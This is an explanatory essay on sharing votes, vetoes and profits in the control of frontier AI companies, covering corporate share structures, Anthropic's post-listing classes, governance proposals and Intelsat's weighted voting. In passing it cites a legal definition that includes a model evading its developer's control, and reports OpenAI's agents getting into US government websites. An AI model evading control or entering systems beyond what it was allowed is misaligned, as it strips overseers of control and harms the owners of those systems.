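# Shared votes, vetoes and profits in the international control of frontier AI companies

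## What joint control of an AI company means

Joint control of an AI company means that several independent parties, such as governments, investors or a public trust, hold votes or vetoes over it, so that no single party decides everything. A handful of companies train the most capable AI systems, and those systems affect people in countries where the companies have no offices and pay no tax. Some researchers would therefore have many states jointly direct these companies, or one project that replaced them. Others would leave control of the companies unchanged and pay the public part of the profits.

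Frontier developers are companies or projects that train AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. Lawmakers need a measurable threshold, so they count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025, text from Counsel Stack) applies the term to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the act covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

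A fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow, though. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so California's threshold is only five times that amount. Belfield instead reserves "frontier" for the largest models yet, so his threshold rises as models get larger.

### Rules, inspections and votes

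Outsiders can constrain a developer by regulating it, inspecting it or taking a share in its decisions, but only the last amounts to joint control.

Regulators write rules, and the company decides whatever the rules leave open. The Californian act requires each large developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and sets penalties for violations. Belfield sketches a stricter future regime in which a company would need a regulator's approval before starting a very large training run. States can also regulate together. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a treaty among the NATO countries and China that would cap the computing power used to train any one system. Each company would still make its own choices below the cap.

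Inspectors find out what a company is doing, but somebody else has to act on their findings. Belfield's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays civilian. An AI counterpart would monitor whether each country's regime meets common safeguards. In July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plans agree on independent testing and a US-led body but differ over Washington's role. None of these arrangements gives outsiders a vote in a company. The accord that technology executives and President Trump signed at the White House in September 2026 is weaker still, because it leaves audits to the companies' own boards. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that the accord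 also provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions.

A party to joint control takes part in decisions. It can vote for a different plan as well as against the one proposed, and it need not show that anybody has broken a rule. The boundary is less clear when parties control access to computing hardware. Belfield discusses chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved the workload with a cryptographic signature, and he likens this to distributing a veto. Finke describes a similar idea in the literature on treaties, in which signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. States with such keys would own no shares and elect no directors, but they would have joint control over training in the sense defined above. A single licensing agency that applies published rules would not have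 joint control.

### What a share carries

An ordinary share carries both voting rights and economic rights. Voting rights are the power to elect directors or to decide matters put to a vote. Economic rights are a claim on the company's profits or value, through dividends, the share price or a contract. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the Delaware Code gives each share one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Someone who holds 10 of a company's 100 shares would normally have a tenth of the votes and a tenth of any dividend.

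Shareholders' votes give them less control than one might expect, because they do not run the company. According to Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students, only the board has the authority to manage the business. The shareholders elect the directors who make up the board, which appoints the chief executive, sets policy and oversees the officers' work. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a majority of the directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides, unless the charter or bylaws require more. On a nine-member board, then, five directors can hold a meeting and three of them can commit the company.

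Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove any director, with or without cause. In an ordinary election, where shareholders vote on each seat separately, a holder with 51 percent of the votes can fill every seat on a nine-member board, leaving a holder with 49 percent with none. The size of a stake is therefore a poor guide to the control it brings. Head Topics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny* relays reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake. With ordinary shares, the government would receive 5 percent of any dividend, but the stake alone would not give it a board seat.

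Control also depends on turnout. The Delaware Code's *Quorum and required vote for stock corporations* (2023) lets companies set the quorum for a shareholders' meeting as low as one third of the shares entitled to vote. If a company with 1,000 shares chose that minimum and required a simple majority of the shares present, holders of 168 shares could pass a motion at a meeting where only 334 shares were present.

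The board makes nearly all the decisions that worry people about AI, such as what to train, how much to spend on testing, when to release a model, and whether to stop. Shareholders don't vote on any of these. The board does need their approval for fundamental changes. The textbook *Functions And Powers Of Directors* gives charter amendments as an example, and Delaware law adds mergers, the sale of substantially all the company's assets, and dissolution. Directors also have duties of loyalty and care, but the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that they owe these to the corporation and its stockholders. People who own no shares are not owed these duties. The charter of a public benefit corporation broadens directors' obligations somewhat by requiring them to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

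A government that bought shares to influence the release of a model would therefore need to put people on the board or have that power written into the charter. Delaware law allows both. A charter may give some of the board's powers to someone else. It may also let one class of shares elect particular directors, as Anthropic's does, and give those directors more votes than their colleagues. Anyone who wants joint control of an existing American company has to rely largely on these provisions, whereas the founders of a treaty organisation can write their own rules.

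### Who has a stake

Investors get votes by default. Staff seldom have many votes, but they can resign, and losing its best researchers badly hurts a developer. Users can switch to another developer. The host government can tax the company, regulate it and, in extreme cases, seize it, while other governments control mainly what it sells on their territory. Writers on AI often treat two other groups as one. The host population is the people of the country or district where a developer or its data centres are located. The affected population is everyone who bears the effects of a developer's systems, wherever they live.

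Residents near data centres in the United States object to the projects' electricity demand, water use and environmental impact, according to Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026), and Ohio and Virginia have moved to reconsider the tax incentives they once offered. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies* reports that a growing number of jurisdictions are approving bans on data centres. These residents are a host population, and they have some influence over the projects because officials they elected can refuse the permits.

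A translator in Manila whose foreign clients replace her with a model that runs in that data centre belongs to the affected population but not to the host population. The data centre needed no permit from her city. Her government could ban the model in the Philippines, but this would not bring her clients back, because they use it elsewhere. She would also struggle to show which developer's model replaced her. A resident of the data centre's town who loses a job in the same way belongs to both groups. The difference matters when designing votes or payments, because a host population has an electoral roll and a list of addresses, and an affected population has neither.

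### The argument from shared risk

The main argument for joint control is that people in many countries ought to share in a developer's decisions because its errors affect them. They have no say in those decisions, and the national regulators who might protect them answer only to their own voters.

An AI company's errors can harm people in other countries. The Californian act's definition of catastrophic risk covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a biological or similar weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. Finke treats the risk as one to all of humanity, not only to the states where the development happens. Anthropic also warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its draft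 prospectus, according to a Reuters account that Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites.

A sceptic can answer that these are forecasts. Görgen recounts that OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the securities regulator in mid-2026, but that is far less serious than 50 deaths, and the sites belonged to the developer's own government. More mundane errors, such as bad medical advice, reach foreigners mostly through products sold in their countries, where local law already applies. This objection seems right, but it still leaves a case for a shared say over whether to train the most capable systems, how to secure them and when to release them, though hardly any for a shared say over prices or product design.

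The institutions now taking shape support the claim that outsiders have no say. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leading companies are creating a national structure to govern themselves. Görgen describes the governments of the Global South as watching from the sidelines. OpenAI has proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, and *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (People Matters) reports that the company's three concerns are commercial competition, national interests and humanity's broader interests. But under the proposal, developers would agree on common standards among themselves. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) would give outsiders a say through a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments.

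The best reply comes from Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people do.) Foreign governments can buy shares, refuse a company access to their markets, use diplomacy, and sue in American courts if a public benefit corporation neglects its mission. Citizens can buy shares or boycott products. Bostrom asks of any such arrangement, "compared to what?", and notes that a nationalised American project would shut out 95.8 percent of the world's population.

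"No say" is therefore too strong, and "very little say, and seldom over the decisions that matter most" is easier to defend. A market ban does not stop a company from training a dangerous system and using it internally. Shares also give most people little influence. Common Dreams cites a New York Times report of a planned Anthropic stock offering at a valuation near $2 trillion. At that valuation, $1,000 would buy about one two-billionth of the company.

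Regulators' loyalty to their own voters can distort a decision even when they are competent and honest. Suppose a training run promises a gain worth 100 to the United States and nothing to anyone else, and carries an expected loss of 1,000 spread evenly over the world's population. Bostrom puts the American share of that population at about 4.2 percent, so Americans would bear a loss of 42. A regulator who counts only Americans would approve this run, which a regulator who counts everyone would refuse. The American regulator would refuse only if the expected worldwide loss exceeded about 2,380.

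A regulator who protects its own voters from a catastrophe also protects people abroad, though less than a regulator for the whole world would. An engineered pandemic that threatens Ohio also threatens Lagos, and a rule made in California binds companies that serve the whole world. This protection is strong for the worst outcomes, since no government wants its own citizens dead. But on the same arithmetic, the domestic regulator would tolerate a chance of catastrophe about 24 times as high as the global regulator would. The difference would shrink if much of the gain went abroad, in cheaper goods or better medicine. For harms such as the translator's lost income, the interests of the host country and of foreigners can conflict, and a regulator protecting its own voters would not protect her as a side effect.

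Even someone who grants all of this might stop short of joint control. The Common Dreams writer accepts the warnings of catastrophe but asks for regulation, in the form of licensing, independent testing and legal authority to halt dangerous work. Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that regulation is enough. If capabilities climb very fast, nobody can draft rules in time, and much will depend on the judgment of the people who hold key positions. But he uses this to argue for close ties between the company and its host government, not for a multinational board. Finke expects states to be less willing to sign an agreement the more sovereignty they must give up.

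Belfield ranked three ways of building advanced AI (a private project, a national one, and a US-led partnership with allied democracies) on seven criteria. The allied partnership came first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding races and resistance to misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. These ranks are his own judgments, and he notes that the field has no consensus. But the pattern is plausible and suggests that the main obstacle to joint control is getting the parties to agree to it.

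### The main proposals

The proposals differ in how much they share and with whom. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses Intelsat as its model, the treaty organisation that built a global satellite network and gave members votes in proportion to investment and use. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would share ownership within one country. It would move half the stock of the largest American AI companies into a public fund, with equal representation on each board, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI*. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gives the bill virtually no chance of passing Congress.

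| Proposal | Who votes | Who is paid | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's open global investment | Shareholders from any country, some perhaps with extra votes | Shareholders | The host government, through its laws; optionally a group of states with keys to the data centres |
| Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" | Member governments by equity, the US with 52 percent | Investors, and non-member countries in good standing | On major decisions, the US alone or any four of the nine founding states |
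| Belfield's allied partnership | The US and allied governments, with companies as partners | The partners, who share access and benefits | The partners decide jointly, under US leadership |
| Sanders's bill | A seven-person federal commission for half the stock, private holders for the rest | Every American, and private holders | The commission, since no majority exists without it |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Existing shareholders | Every citizen, through the fund | Nobody new |
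| Landemore's citizens' assembly | Members who represent humanity's diversity | Nobody; its task is pace, not profit | The assembly, over the pace of development |

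## How votes are separated from profits

Delaware law gives each share one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Many founders write a different rule into the charter before they sell stock, so that they can raise money from the public and keep control even if they own little of the company. A charter could use the same techniques to share control, by giving votes to a foreign government or a citizens' body that owns no stock.

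### Share classes, special shares and trusts

The usual method is to divide the stock into classes with unequal votes. Every share receives the same dividend, but the founders keep shares with, for example, ten votes each and sell shares with one. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap hold such stock, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 41 percent had more than one class of stock, up from about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. These figures come from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, and are cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

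A company can also sell non-voting shares, whose holders collect dividends and gain when the price rises but do not help elect the board. A supplier or large customer may accept such shares because it cares more about the return, or about the commercial relationship, than about who sits on the board.

A special share lets its holder elect a fixed number of directors and need not carry a claim on profits. Because the board runs the company, this gives more direct power than a large number of ordinary votes. Anthropic has used such a share class, Class T, since 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which Class T holders would elect one of the company's five directors, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets.

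A founder or investor who held such a share would have a financial interest in how they used it. Anthropic therefore gave it to a trust, a legal arrangement in which trustees control property for a stated purpose and not for their own benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as five financially disinterested people.

A shareholder can also sign a proxy, a private agreement that lets somebody else vote the shares. Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has irrevocable proxies to vote 4,621,120 shares owned by donor-advised funds, which are accounts that people use to set money aside for charity.

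### Measuring the gap

The vote-profit gap is a holder's percentage of the votes minus their percentage of the profits. In a company with one class of ordinary shares, every holder's gap is zero. A class's percentage of the votes is its number of shares times the votes each share carries, divided by the total votes of all classes.

Bostrom illustrates his model of a company open to investors everywhere with shares that carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes. Suppose such a company has 100 shares that all pay the same dividend. Eighty carry one vote each, 19 carry ten, and one carries 1,000.

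| Votes per share | Shares | Percentage of profits | Votes | Percentage of votes | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 6.3 | −73.7 |
| 10 | 19 | 19 | 190 | 15.0 | −4.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 78.7 | +77.7 |

The holder of the thousand-vote share earns 1 percent of the profits but casts about 79 percent of the votes, enough to outvote everyone else combined. Owners of the ten-vote shares have a smaller portion of the votes than of the profits, despite their extra votes, because a share's voting power depends on how many votes the other classes carry.

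Fixed multiples also lose their effect as a company raises money, because every new one-vote share adds a vote to the other side. In this example, the other holders would have as many votes as the thousand-vote share once the company had issued 730 new one-vote shares, more than seven times the number of shares it started with. The thousand-vote share would then be one of 830 and earn 0.12 percent of the profits. Founders who expect to sell stock for decades would rather have a majority that new shares can't reduce, and Anthropic's founders now have one.

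### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that its offering had closed, with investors buying 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. The Tech Portal values the company at about $1.1 trillion at that price, well below the $2 trillion in earlier reports.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus filed two days before trading began, describes five classes of stock, of which only Class A was offered to the public.

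| Class | Holder | Percentage of profits (estimate) | Percentage of general votes | Directors elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, earlier investors, founders and staff | 57 | 49.9 | None without Founder LLC's agreement |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | 43 | 0 | None |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company of seven co-founders | 0 | 50.1 | Three of seven |
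| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | 0 | 0 | Four of seven |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | 0 | Limited matters only | None |

The general votes are those on matters put to all shareholders, including the election of three directors. The profit percentages are estimates from rounded figures. Financial Express reports that each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares after the offering, or 3.2 percent of the class, which implies about 7.5 billion Class A shares. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon's 1.92 billion shares are about 14.7 percent of the company, which implies about 13.1 billion Class A and Class N shares together. The Tech Portal's valuation implies nearly the same total. Anthropic enlarged the offering after publishing these percentages, so the true figures for existing holders are slightly lower.

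Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the charter resets the weight of the single Class F share for each vote, so that it always carries 50.1 percent of the total. With 7.5 billion Class A shares outstanding, the Class F share has a little over 7.5 billion votes. If Anthropic sold another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would gain about a billion votes. Amazon's Class N shares would generally convert to Class A if Amazon sold them to an unrelated buyer. That would add voters to Class A, but the class would still have 49.9 percent of the vote.

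Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and on ordinary matters a majority of four decides how the LLC votes the Class F share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). The other three can't withhold their part of the 50.1 percent, because the LLC casts it as a block. Some decisions need a higher threshold, according to Libnanews. If the founders can't form a majority, the LLC generally divides the Class F vote in the same proportions as the Class A vote, so the other shareholders can then affect the result.

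The founders also vote their own Class A shares, which give each of them about 1.6 percent of the general vote. All seven together cast about 61.3 percent (50.1 + 7 × 1.6). Four founders acting against the other three would cast about 56.5 percent (50.1 + 4 × 1.6).

The founders' economic stake depends on which shares are counted. Financial Express's figures add up to about 1.67 billion shares for the seven founders after the offering. That is 22 percent of Class A, but Class A excludes the business partners' shares, which earn the same profits. The founders hold about 13 percent of all outstanding Class A and Class N shares. The Tech Portal gives a fully diluted value of $1.5 trillion, which includes shares the company may have to issue later, for example to employees with stock options. On that basis the founders' stake is about 9 percent. The gap between their votes and their share of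 profits is therefore about 48 percentage points on outstanding shares and 52 points fully diluted.

If every Class A and Class N share carried one vote and Class F didn't exist, the founders would have about 13 percent of the votes. Giving business partners non-voting stock raises this to 22 percent because it reduces the total number of votes. Class F adds another 39 points, bringing the founders to about 61 percent.

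The gap between the founders' share of the votes and their share of the profits will probably widen, because they have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 percent of their shares. If all seven kept their pledges, they would have about 2.6 percent of the profits and 52 percent of the votes. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that each founder may sell or give away 98 percent of the stock held at the listing before losing a say over Class F. At that limit, they would have about 0.26 percent of the profits and still just over half the votes.

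Other Class A holders own about 44 percent of the company and cast about 39 percent of the general votes, but Anthropic warns them that they can't change a result "regardless of how they vote". A united group with the other 61 percent can outvote them. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon has 14.6 percent of outstanding stock in the final prospectus and no general vote.

The founders decide what shareholders approve, but they don't control the whole company, because the trust elects four of the seven directors. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, rightly objects to adding the trust's power to the founders' as though both were percentages of one vote. Under Delaware law, the board must propose a merger or an ordinary charter amendment before shareholders vote on it. A board majority chosen by the trust could therefore refuse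 to propose a merger the founders wanted, and the founders could vote down a merger the board proposed.

It is debatable how evenly this divides power. The trust doesn't manage the company or set its strategy. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust's four seats are a strong check on the founders only while a good part of the staff supports the trust.

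### What the gap protects

Anthropic cites its mission as the reason for the arrangement. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, quotes the filing's warning that the structure could lead to decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests, even in the long term. The founders presumably want the freedom to make such decisions.

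Suppose Anthropic's board delayed a new model for three months to fix a safety problem, and this cost a tenth of a quarter's revenue. Based on the $16.96 billion the company took in during the third quarter of 2026, that would be about $1.7 billion. In a company with one class of stock, angry investors could propose directors who promised to release models sooner, and a majority of the votes would elect them. Anthropic's investors can't do this, and a hostile buyer couldn't take over the company and reverse the decision. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports the company's statement that the structure makes unwanted mergers and the removal of directors harder.

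Secure control might also let managers plan further ahead, and Ritter's data look encouraging. Lichtenberg reports that technology companies with two or more classes of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But this is weak evidence that separating votes from profits helps. Investors accept poor voting terms most readily from founders whose companies they are eager to own, so better companies may be the ones that can demand such terms. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a secure founder starts to make mistakes. And share prices measure returns to investors, who aren't the people the mission is supposed to protect.

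Shareholders are only one source of commercial pressure, and perhaps not the main one. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, of which about $70.7 billion falls due within twelve months of the end of September. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on that date and expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. It could survive a slow year, but it could hardly meet the rest of its commitments without very large revenue, no matter how secure the founders' votes are. Suppliers who hold non-voting stock also have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

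The founders' decisions also affect their own wealth. At $83 a share, each holds stock worth nearly $20 billion, and holding back a model would lower its value. This complicates a standard objection to unequal votes, that people who control a company but own little of it don't bear the losses from their mistakes. If a bad decision destroyed $10 billion of Anthropic's value, the seven founders would now lose about $1.3 billion. With 0.26 percent of the shares, they would lose about $26 million. An investor should worry about a stake that small, but someone mainly concerned that profit will push the company to take risks might welcome it, since people with little stock also gain little from rushing.

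### Who can remove the people in control

The stronger objection is that nobody outside a small circle can replace the founders if their judgment turns out to be poor. Class F has no expiry date. According to Libnanews, the main way it can end is if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. After a further 450 days, the company takes the share back without paying for it. Class F could therefore continue with only three founders, two of whom would be a majority. As a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, Anthropic is also exempt from some requirements for independent directors. Financial Express reports that Anthropic expects to use the exemption for its board nominations committee, though its audit and pay committees will consist entirely of independent directors.

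Meta's voting structure protected a founder who disagreed with outside investors when they asked for more caution. The Straits Times recounts that the company resisted activist shareholders for years when they raised children's safety at annual meetings, and agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. One case doesn't show that shareholders are usually the more careful party, but it undermines the assumption that investors always push for speed.

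Anthropic spreads control over seven people, where Meta concentrates it in one, and it also has the trust. These are improvements, since a reckless founder would need the support of three colleagues. But the seven have worked together for years, and the trustees choose their own successors. Foreign governments, users and people who lose work to the models have no say in choosing either group. The case for separating votes from profits therefore rests on confidence in particular people, and it is hard to see how an outsider could check whether they deserve it before they make a serious mistake.

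### Seating governments or the public

Foreign states already own part of Anthropic. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, has invested more than $4.5 billion, according to Asianet Newsable, whose *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* lists the Qatar Investment Authority among the participants in a 2025 funding round. Neither fund elects a director. Even a government that acquired half of all Class A shares, more than any foreign fund could manage, would have just under 25 percent of the general votes, and Founder LLC could outvote it every time. Senator Sanders's bill would meet the same obstacle if it transferred only stock, so its demand for equal representation on company boards is the more important half of the proposal.

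A special share would work better. Anthropic could create a new class modelled on Class T, with no claim on profits, and give its single share to a group of foreign governments. Suppose that share elected two directors and the board grew from seven to nine, with the trust still electing four and Founder LLC three. With everyone present, a decision would need five votes. If each group's directors voted together, any two groups could carry a decision but none could do so alone, so the governments would have as much bargaining power with two seats as the trust has with four. The trust might reasonably refuse, because it would lose its majority. If it elected five of the nine directors instead, the governments' directors would see the board's papers and could argue their case, but they could not change the outcome when the trust's directors voted together.

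To create this class, the company would have to amend its charter, which requires a proposal from the board and a majority of the general vote. Founder LLC can supply that majority by itself. The trust would probably have to consent if the change weakened its own rights, and Class E might also give employees a vote. Public shareholders would have little say. Because voting power is separate from ownership, the few insiders who can shut everyone else out could also admit a foreign government over the objections of investors who own most of the company.

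American law on foreign investment is a harder obstacle than company law. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can review even a small foreign stake in a company with critical technology if the stake comes with a board seat, and the president can block the deal. Congress or the executive branch would probably have to grant an exemption before foreign governments could rely on their board seats.

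Foreign governments could gain a say in choosing directors through the trust, without a charter amendment. Zinner reports that one of the trust's five places was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus, and the other trustees could fill it with a nominee of foreign governments. One trustee couldn't choose a director alone, but if governments nominated three of the five, they could in effect pick four of the seven directors, a majority of the board. Founders who value the trust for its independence would have good reason to resist that, and a binding right to nominate would require a change to the trust's own rules.

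A director whom a government such as Brazil's had helped to elect would have the same duties as the other directors, and so couldn't simply vote on its instructions or pass it the company's secrets. Anthropic's directors must also weigh the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, but those people can't sue to enforce this duty. Delaware allows only stockholders to do so, and in a listed company they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, that was about 24,100 Anthropic shares, which a foreign ministry could easily afford but a translator who had lost her clients could not. Delaware's legislature could give affected people the right to sue, or a company could grant it by contract, but either would need a workable test of who counts as affected.

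A special share must belong to a person or an organisation, so somebody also has to hold it on the public's behalf. This could be a trust, an elected commission or a citizens' assembly, each with its own rules for choosing members. Governments have the advantage that they already exist and can sign documents. But if several shared one special share, they would have to decide how many votes countries such as Brazil, India and Luxembourg should each have in choosing their two directors.

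## Votes weighted by country

Governments that share control of an organisation can divide the votes equally, by population, or by how much each invests in it or uses it. If Brazil, India and Luxembourg had one vote each, Luxembourg would have as much say as India, which has about two thousand times as many people. If votes followed population, India would have about 87 percent of them and could outvote the other two combined.

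Intelsat, the organisation that owned the first global system of communications satellites, weighted votes by investment and use. One member, the United States, had most of the money and technology, and the others did not want to join merely as its customers. A joint AI project would have the same problem.

### Intelsat's interim rules

In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to build a global satellite system with other countries. According to William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the Kennedy administration wanted a quick success in the space race. It also feared that AT&T, which dominated American telephony, would otherwise build a system that served only rich countries. The United States negotiated with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia, and kept the talks out of the United Nations, where it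 expected developing countries to demand one vote each. The parties signed an interim agreement in August 1964.

Each member's quota set its share of the construction costs, the ownership and the votes. The negotiators estimated quotas from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. In the treaty's annex, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the United States has 61.0 percent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Forethought gives the American starting share as 60.1 percent, but the annex's quotas add up to 100 only with 61.0.

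The agreement put construction costs at $200 million, so the American share came to $122 million. Vatican City, with the smallest quota, owed $100,000. A quota of 1.5 percent, or $3 million, earned a seat on the governing committee, and smaller members could pool their quotas to reach it.

Under a simple majority, the United States could have settled everything with its own 61 votes. For fourteen matters, including the choice of satellite system, budgets, charges to users, large contracts and launches, the agreement instead required at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. The United States therefore needed at least 12.5 of the other members' 39 votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so at least one European member had to agree.

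But the Europeans could not block decisions on the first satellites indefinitely. If the committee went sixty days without deciding on their design, budgets, contracts or launches, the margin dropped to 8.5, exactly the combined votes of Canada, Australia and Japan. On matters outside the fourteen, the committee had to seek unanimity first but could then decide by a simple majority. According to Forethought, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

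The required margins also protected the original partners less as new members joined. Newcomers could take up to 17 percent of the quotas in total, and everyone else's quota shrank in proportion, so the American quota could fall no lower than 50.6 percent (61 × 0.83). If newcomers had taken all 17 percent, the United States could have got its 12.5 extra votes from them and passed any of the fourteen matters over the united opposition of its eighteen original partners. American negotiators expected to persuade developing countries easily, so the partners had reason to worry.

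### Measuring voting power

A member's percentage of the votes is a poor measure of its influence, for the same reason that a shareholder with 49 percent of a company may be unable to elect any directors. In the 1960s the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed measuring influence by how often a member's vote decides the outcome. A member is critical to a combination of members that could pass a motion if the motion would fail without that member's vote. Banzhaf's index is the number of combinations to which a member is critical, divided by the total of these numbers for all members.

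Suppose three countries have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51. The first country can pass it with the second, the third, or both. The first country's votes are needed in all three combinations, while each of the others' votes are needed in only one. Their Banzhaf index figures are therefore 60, 20 and 20 percent, so the country with 49 votes has no more power than the country with one.

The table applies the measure to Intelsat in 1964. It treats the fifteen European signatories as one voter, because they negotiated as a bloc.

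| Member | Votes | Power: simple majority (%) | Power: the fourteen matters (%) | Power: after sixty days (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 100 | 50 | 47 |
| Europe | 30.5 | 0 | 50 | 37 |
| Canada | 3.75 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Australia | 2.75 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Japan | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

On ordinary matters, the other members' 39 votes never changed a result. The 12.5 margin made Europe as powerful as the United States, because neither could pass anything without the other. The sixty-day rule then gave Canada, Australia and Japan some power, because their combined votes could replace Europe's.

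Europe's 50 percent depended on its members voting together. To block one of the fourteen matters, opponents needed more than 26.5 votes. Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Switzerland had only 24.8 votes in total, so the United States could have outvoted all five if the smaller European members, Canada, Australia and Japan had sided with it.

Banzhaf's index also treats every combination of votes as equally likely, and it leaves out persuasion, threats and side deals. For example, Intelsat needed foreign governments to allow ground stations on their territory, so those governments could get concessions that their votes alone would not have won. The index is most reliable when it is zero, because any influence a member with no voting power has must come from outside the voting rules.

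### The rules of 1973

The allies accepted the interim terms partly because the United States promised to renegotiate them. The 1964 agreement required the later arrangements to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, to protect the money already invested, and to give all parties a chance to help set general policy. The target date for the new terms was January 1970, but they did not take effect until February 1973. Their text is in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

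Under the new treaty, each member's investment share was its percentage of all use of the satellites. Under a companion treaty, the Operating Agreement (hosted by the Aerospace Corporation, 2021), Intelsat recalculated the shares every March from each member's charges over the previous six months. No share could fall below 0.05 percent, but the American share no longer had a separate floor, so it would fall if other countries' traffic grew faster. A member's share determined how much capital it supplied and how much it got back. Intelsat aimed to pay a return close to the cost of borrowing on world markets, so members had little profit to argue over.

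Votes on the new Board of Governors were based on the part of each share that came from international and similar traffic, but no governor could cast more than 40 percent of the total. The other governors divided any excess equally. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of how many votes they had.

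Suppose the board had 25 governors and the United States had 52 percent of the traffic. The United States would supply 52 percent of the capital but cast 40 percent of the votes, and the other 12 percentage points would be split equally among the other 24 governors, half a point each. To pass a motion, it would need the support of at least three other governors with at least 26.7 percent of the votes between them. It could not veto a motion alone and would need three allies to block one, because the other 22 governors could outvote it if it had only two.

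Small countries had more ways to take part than before. Up to five groups of at least five members could each send a governor, however little they had invested. All members also met in an assembly that considered long-term policy and decided on proposed treaty amendments. Each country had one vote in the assembly, and substantive decisions needed the support of two-thirds of those present and voting.

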